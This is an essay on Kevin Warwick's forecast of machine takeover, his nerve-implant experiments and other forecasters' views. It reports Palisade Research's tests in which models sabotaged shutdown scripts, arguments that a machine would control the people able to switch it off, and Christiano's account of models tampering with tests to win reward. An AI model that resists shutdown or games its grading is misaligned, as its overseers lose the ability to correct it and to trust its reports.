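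Omohundro's side can reply that people who are free to switch a machine off remain a threat to it, so a capable enough machine would gain by controlling them. That seems right, provided that control would take few of the machine's resources and none of its other goals weighed heavily against it. Whitby and Oliver were therefore wrong that there was "no reason at all" to expect machines to acquire a motive for domination, but right that nobody had shown it to be inevitable.

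### Do AI models resist shutdown?

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested this in 2025 by giving language models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model went on to the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown or interfere with the script that carried it out.

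In Palisade's first report, from July 2025, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not asked to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish extended the test to other companies' models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) and found sabotage rates as high as 97% in some conditions. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

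Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the models were confused about their orders. The models had instructions to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the two researchers specified that allowing shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade reported that some models still interfered with shutdown in its later runs, even with clearer instructions.

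*Existential Indifference* (2026) offers another explanation for self-preservation in experiments of this kind. The human writing that models learn from is full of people trying to stay alive, so the models most likely reproduce that pattern rather than reason that survival serves their goals.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation is the most convincing for the original result, since a change of wording removed the behaviour. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its mathematics problems is doing what Omohundro expected of the chess machine. The experiment gives his argument some support, though only in a small artificial setting and with models more than a year old. It gives much less support to Warwick's "will to survive", because a desire to survive for its own sake should not vanish when someone clarifies the task.

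### Could people still switch the machines off?

Warwick expected readers to object that people can always switch a machine off. He replied that switching off your own side's military machines would leave you very vulnerable. He thought switching off the internet was impossible because it was too big and people depended on it too much. Speaking to Swain, he cited the computers that run the stock market as another example, and suggested that in many ways machines had already taken over.

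Machines that people depend on do not have to resist being switched off, because people keep them running for their own reasons. This dependence does reduce people's freedom, but "takeover" is a poor description of it. People in 1997 could not do without the electricity grid, yet it did not rule them. Dependence becomes dangerous in Warwick's sense only if the system people depend on also has goals that conflict with theirs.

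Whitby and Oliver took a similar view of machines that are everywhere. Whitby notes that most people would be surprised by how many electric motors they have at home, and that nobody needs to worry about them. Devices that run software and communicate with one another are different, because a change in one can spread quickly to the rest. The paper therefore recommends close scrutiny of any government order that requires all citizens to have a particular relationship to technology.

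Andrew worried more about disasters short of a takeover. People might enlist machines in their wars, ignore harmful side effects for the sake of short-term benefits, or come to rely on a system with an undiscovered fault. His example of such a fault, in 1999, was the millennium bug. He thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" in imagining an imminent, deliberate and organised takeover, and pointed out that people can persist in a disastrous course while nominally in control.

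Andrew also had the best objection to the idea that people would lose a fight with rebel machines. He argued that a breakaway group of machines would face people working together with the machines that had stayed loyal, whereas Warwick had compared a machine with an isolated human brain. This makes a takeover look less likely. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva made the same point in the journal Human Physiology in 2000. They regarded machines as "man-made human organs", expected people to give them human goals, and thought an occasional rogue machine would be no worse than a human maniac. They called Warwick's predictions of rebellion "grossly exaggerated".

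This reply is strong if machines go wrong one at a time, as maniacs do, but much weaker if they go wrong together. When a company runs thousands of copies of one model, they all share the same faults, so whatever turned one copy against its owners could also affect the copies guarding it. People would also need a way to tell which machines were loyal, and past good behaviour would not be enough evidence, since a machine that has done no harm only because it lacks the ability will become less safe as it improves.

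## What way out did Warwick offer, and how did other early forecasters differ?

Warwick offered two remedies, an international treaty and linking human brains to computers. The treaty appears in the publishers' 1997 and 1998 descriptions of the book. Linking brains to computers became his main answer from 1998, and he tried the first steps on his own arm.

### The treaty

Century said Warwick was urging an "anti-proliferation treaty", a phrase that recalls nuclear arms control. Arrow kept the proposal in its description of the 1998 paperback, but neither publisher gave the treaty's terms.

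A treaty would have to define the machines it banned, and inspectors would need a way to find them. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it. Machine intelligence had no such bottleneck in 1997, when anyone with a computer could work on it. (The most capable AI models now need huge numbers of scarce chips, so a treaty would probably be easier to police today than when Warwick proposed it.)

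The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a ban might fail, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first.

In April 1998, Warwick introduced a brainstorming evening in London on how to stop machines from enslaving people. According to an account that Spudboy100 (2002) copied to a mailing list, the race to develop AI was "very difficult to halt". The participants, none of whom seems to have had a workable plan, suggested giving the robots the moon, training a James Bond-style team to destroy hostile ones, and setting up zones that did not depend on computers.

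### When did merging become the answer?

There is no good evidence that the 1997 book proposed merging with machines. Warwick offered no remedy in his newspaper article the day after publication, and the publishers mentioned only the treaty. Andrew mentioned neither merging nor the treaty in his long review of the revised edition, so his silence on merging proves little.

The idea of merging with machines is older than the book. Connor quotes Warwick in 1995 on "clipping extra power on to our brains", and Warwick told Abram that he and his colleagues first discussed implanting a chip in a person in about 1996 or 1997. The book may therefore mention the idea, but it would be wrong to present merging as the book's solution without a passage that supports this.

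By September 1998 Warwick was arguing publicly that silicon implants could help people keep up with machines, an idea he credited to "a school of thought" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin*. He asked readers to imagine having a computer's memory at their disposal and seeing with X-rays or ultrasound.

Warwick made his fullest argument in *Cyborg 1.0* (2000), an article for Wired. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves and then defer to them. A person wired to such a machine could use its memory and mathematical ability directly. Extra sensors could send the nervous system signals that people cannot normally detect, and two linked people could exchange ideas without first turning them into speech. Any advance in machine intelligence would then make linked people more capable too. Warwick called such people cyborgs, meaning part human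 and part machine.

But in the same article Warwick said that merging gave humans "a chance to hang in there a bit longer", and that he hoped to give them a little more time. On that account, merging only delays the problem.

Warwick later became more confident. *I, Cyborg*, his account of the implants, came out in Britain in 2002. According to The Independent's *I, Cyborg, by Kevin Warwick*, the last chapter is written as if in 2050, when everyone is connected to the internet and enhanced with silicon. Warwick had also set the labour camps in *March of the Machines* in 2050.

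In his review of the hardback, John Durant asked why Warwick went on with cybernetic research if robots were about to rule the world. By 1998, the idea of merging people with machines also let Warwick answer that the research might help people keep up. This answer is only partial, since work on learning robots helped machines advance too.

### A chip that opened doors

On 24 August 1998 George Boulos, a family doctor, implanted a glass capsule about an inch long under the skin of Warwick's upper left arm. The capsule held a radio identification device that needed no battery. A coil in the device turned radio waves from a reader into a small current, which powered a signal identifying the device.

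The Reading building already had a system that tracked people by smartcard. With the chip in his arm, a computer could follow Warwick from room to room, open the door to his laboratory, switch on lights and greet him at the entrance. Boulos removed the capsule after nine days. It was brittle and not designed for a human body. Warwick recalled that one capsule exploded when the team boiled it to sterilise it.

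The experiment achieved Warwick's stated aim of showing that a chip inside a person could exchange signals with a building. The chip had no connection to his nerves, and The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that a smartcard in his jacket pocket would have produced the same effects.

Warwick also reported that within a few days he felt attached to the computer, and that when Boulos took out the chip he felt "as though a friend had just died". He treated this as a hint of what closer links would do to people. It is weak evidence, because he knew exactly what the chip was and had been looking forward to it, and because people also grow fond of machines without implants, such as their cars.

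### One hundred electrodes

The second implant was much more ambitious. On 14 March 2002 surgeons in Oxford fired an array of 100 tiny electrodes into the median nerve at Warwick's left wrist. This nerve carries signals between the brain and part of the hand. In *The Bionic Connection*, Selim and Drinkell (2002) describe 22 wires running under the skin to a connector below his elbow, where a circuit amplified and digitised the nerve signals.

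The operation was risky. Warwick told Mason, in *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*, that the only published work with the array had been on the sciatic nerves of chickens, and that his surgeons had practised on supermarket meat. One of them warned him that he could lose the use of his hand. He kept the use of his hand, and the array stayed in for about three months.

Warwick's team used the electrodes both to read signals from his nerve and to send signals into it. When he moved his hand, a computer used the nerve's signals to operate a robot hand, an electric wheelchair and the lights in his laboratory. In one trial, he controlled the robot hand in Reading from Columbia University in New York. Sensors in its fingertips sent signals back over the internet, and the pulses into his nerve became more frequent as the grip tightened. He used this feedback to make the robot hand hold an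 object gently.

In another test, he wore a blindfold while ultrasonic sensors measured the distance to nearby objects. He received more pulses as an object came closer, which gave him a real but crude extra sense.

On 10 June 2002 Boulos put electrodes into a nerve in the arm of Warwick's wife, Irena. Each time she closed her hand, Warwick felt a pulse, which he compared to a mild electric shock. He regarded it as the first electronic communication between two human nervous systems and thought of Alexander Graham Bell's first telephone call.

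The telegraph would be a better comparison. Suppose Irena had sent a message by either closing her hand or keeping it open once a second. Five such signals give 2^5 = 32 combinations, enough for the alphabet, so a five-letter word would take 25 seconds. Speaking at 150 words a minute, she could have said the word in 0.4 seconds, about 60 times faster.

In Wired, Warwick said he hoped to record the signals produced by happiness, or by a couple of glasses of wine, and play them back later. The Independent's reviewer objected that alcohol works by changing brain chemistry, and that stimulating a nerve cannot imitate this. The results Warwick described to Abram and Mason involved movement, touch and distance, but no replayed moods.

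Other scientists were divided. Inman Harvey of Sussex University told Selim and Drinkell that Warwick's predictions were "ridiculous". Philip Kennedy, who had implanted electrodes in the brains of paralysed patients, thought the work should be taken seriously because any observation on a human was important in such a new field. Both views are reasonable, since the experiment was a useful early test of an electrode array in a human nerve but provided almost no support for telepathy or greater intelligence.

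### Would merging keep people in charge?

Neither implant made Warwick more intelligent, and neither was in his brain. In 2008 he told Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* that he hoped to have a brain implant by 2015. In 2019 he told Abram that, as far as he knew, nobody had done further enhancement experiments with the array, although researchers had used it to help a handful of paralysed people.

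John Chapin, a neuroscientist who had steered rats using electrodes in their brains, thought that sending thoughts from one brain to another was "effectively impossible". He told Selim and Drinkell that simple movements are localised in one part of the brain, while abstract thought and emotion are spread throughout it. Warwick replied that sending thoughts might be extremely difficult but that brains are very good at adapting to new signals. His ultrasonic test illustrates that adaptation, but it doesn't follow that a brain could adapt to someone else's ideas, because nobody knew which signals to send.

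The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* questioned why the machinery had to go inside the body. A telescope already lets people see superhumanly far, and the door-opening chip could go in a disabled person's wheelchair. The objection is stronger now that people can get much of what Warwick wanted, including a vast memory and instant mathematics, by typing a question to an AI model. The model often answers faster than they can read, and a faster connection would not help them understand the answer or decide whether to trust it.

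Even if engineers solved all of this, a linked person would be part brain and part computer, and the computer part would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same. Warwick's own argument about military systems would then apply to that person. If waiting for a general's approval is too slow, waiting for the brain of a linked general is too slow as well. The side that lets the computer part decide will act first, which would leave the human attached to the system but no longer in control of it.

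A two-way link could also carry commands to the person. Warwick mentioned in Wired that researchers in Tokyo had sent signals to a cockroach's motor neurons to steer it, regardless of where it was trying to go. Chapin's rats are a closer case, because he could guide them from a laptop. These experiments give anyone who fears that machines will control people a reason to hesitate before connecting machines to the human nervous system.

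Warwick expected the link to change people's values too. He wondered in Wired whether a cyborg might come to value machines more than another human life. If so, merging with machines might produce people who no longer minded a takeover.

It would also leave some people out. In *I, Cyborg*, according to the London Review of Books, Warwick warned that those who remain "mere humans" are likely to become a "sub-species". He told Scientific American that there would be humans in the future "just like we have cows now". This repeats the comparison with farm animals from *March of the Machines*, but with cyborgs in charge instead of machines. For anyone who refused an implant or could not afford one, rule by cyborgs might be little better than rule by machines. This also supports Hal Finney's complaint in 1999 that people are at least as likely as machines to be the villains.

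### What brain implants can do now

Medical implants have improved greatly since 2002. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man whose paralysis had made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, a computer decoded his attempts to speak and got 97.5% of the words right. He held conversations at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of ordinary speed.

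Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, first put its implant in a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes, and people with paralysis use it to move a cursor and play computer games.

The gains for these patients are very large. But both devices restore an ability most people already have, and neither makes its user better at mathematics or gives them a computer's memory. AI models went from halting conversation to research mathematics in a few years, so if this is the race Warwick described, machines are well ahead.

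Warwick welcomed the new companies. In the interview with Mason, probably from 2017 because Neuralink had only just appeared, he agreed "a hundred percent" with building implants in response to the threat from AI. He said that the best humans could otherwise hope for was life as pets or in a zoo, and concluded, "if you can't beat them join them". The title of a later interview, BBVA OpenMind's *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*, suggests that he has kept to this position.

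### How other forecasters saw it

The prediction of machine rule was more than a century old when Warwick made it. In an 1863 letter called *Darwin among the Machines*, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote that people were breeding machines as farmers breed animals, and that the machines would one day be supreme. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* reports that Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Warwick used the same comparison with animals but reached the opposite conclusion. Butler still recommended "war to the death" against every machine (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012), though it is hard to tell how serious he was.

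The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected that machines would be able to improve by talking to one another and would soon surpass people. After that, he said, people should expect the machines to take control.

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, added a more precise mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Vinge built his 1993 forecast on this argument. Warwick also expected machines to improve themselves, but his argument relied much more on competition between people and on machines' resistance to shutdown.

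Earlier writers had also proposed merging people with machines. Vinge had proposed "intelligence amplification", which included closer links between people and computers, as a safer route than building a separate machine. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had suggested in *Mind Children* (1988) that people might transfer their minds into machines. He returned to the subject in *Robot* (1998), shortly before the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

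Casti (1999) reviewed those two books together for Nature in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*. Moravec and Kurzweil both expected machines to replace humans as the leading intelligence on earth by about the middle of the century, very close to Warwick's date, but neither was alarmed. Moravec saw intelligent robots as humanity's children and thought people should want the robots to surpass them. Kurzweil thought neural implants would gradually remove the difference between people and machines.

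Hugo de Garis was gloomier than any of them. In 1999 he wrote that he expected a terrible war between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them.

| Forecaster | How machines get ahead | When | Attitude | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (1863) | People keep improving them, as if by breeding | No date | Alarmed, perhaps in jest | Destroy every machine |
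| Turing (1951) | They learn from one another | No date | Calm | None |
| Good (1965) | They design better machines | Probably before 2000 | Hopeful | A machine docile enough to explain how to control it |
| Moravec (1988, 1998) | Robots catch up with people, then pass them | Around 2040 | Welcoming | Move human minds into machines |
| Vinge (1993) | They design better machines | 2005–2030 | Fearful | Amplify human intelligence |
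| Warwick (1997–2002) | Rivals hand them power and they resist shutdown | By 2050 | Fearful, later keen on implants | A treaty, then merging |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Computing power grows exponentially | By about 2030 | Optimistic | Merge |
| De Garis (1999) | People choose to build them | Later this century | Torn | None; he expected war |

Warwick's ideas were therefore mostly borrowed or shared. The treaty has no counterpart among the other forecasts in the table, but he did not develop it. Unlike Kurzweil and Moravec, who wrote about linking minds to machines, Warwick tested part of his remedy on himself, with wires coming out of his arm. He also described defeat in unusual detail, including how many hours a day the labourers work, whereas Good said only that control might be a problem.

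### Enthusiasm and alarm

People at the time reacted very differently to Warwick's mixture of dread and delight. On 20 October 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer who wanted to build superhuman AI, praised Warwick's "high-tech playfulness" on a mailing list after reading his interview in Salon. Yudkowsky wrote that if everyone could face the creation of superhuman AI with Warwick's enthusiasm, "I would not fear the outcome".

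About ten hours later, Fehlinger quoted that sentence back at him and followed it with the labour camps from the 2050 chapter, adding no argument. Yudkowsky had already seen the general forecast, since the Salon interview quoted Warwick as believing in "the doom and gloom", and he admired the enthusiasm anyway. But the interview contained nothing as grim as the camps.

Yudkowsky was no more cautious about dates than Warwick. In his 1999 post *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, he gave a 95% probability that life as people knew it would end between 2005 and 2040, and he was looking forward to it. He later changed his mind completely and became one of the best-known advocates of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, went through a similar change more quickly. He was taken aback when Kurzweil persuaded him that intelligent robots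 were a near-term possibility, and he went on to argue that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work (Joy, 2000), a proposal closer to Warwick's treaty than to his implants.

### Christiano's warning

In a recent forecast, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (November 2026).

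Christiano shares Warwick's conclusion but reasons from the way companies train their models. Training rewards a model for a high score, which is only a stand-in for helping people. Suppose an automatic test checks whether a model has fixed a fault in a program. The model can earn the reward by fixing the fault or by tampering with the test. If tampering is easier and nobody notices, training strengthens that habit. Christiano worries that models are learning to game their grading in this way, and that a much more capable model could do the same to the people supervising it.

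This argument does not assume that intelligence alone brings dominance or that a machine wants to survive. Researchers can also check part of it now by counting how often models cheat on tests, whereas nobody could check Warwick's comparison with farm animals. It also calls for a different remedy, because an implant would not correct what a model had learned to pursue, and it would give a model that had learned to deceive its supervisors direct access to their nervous systems.
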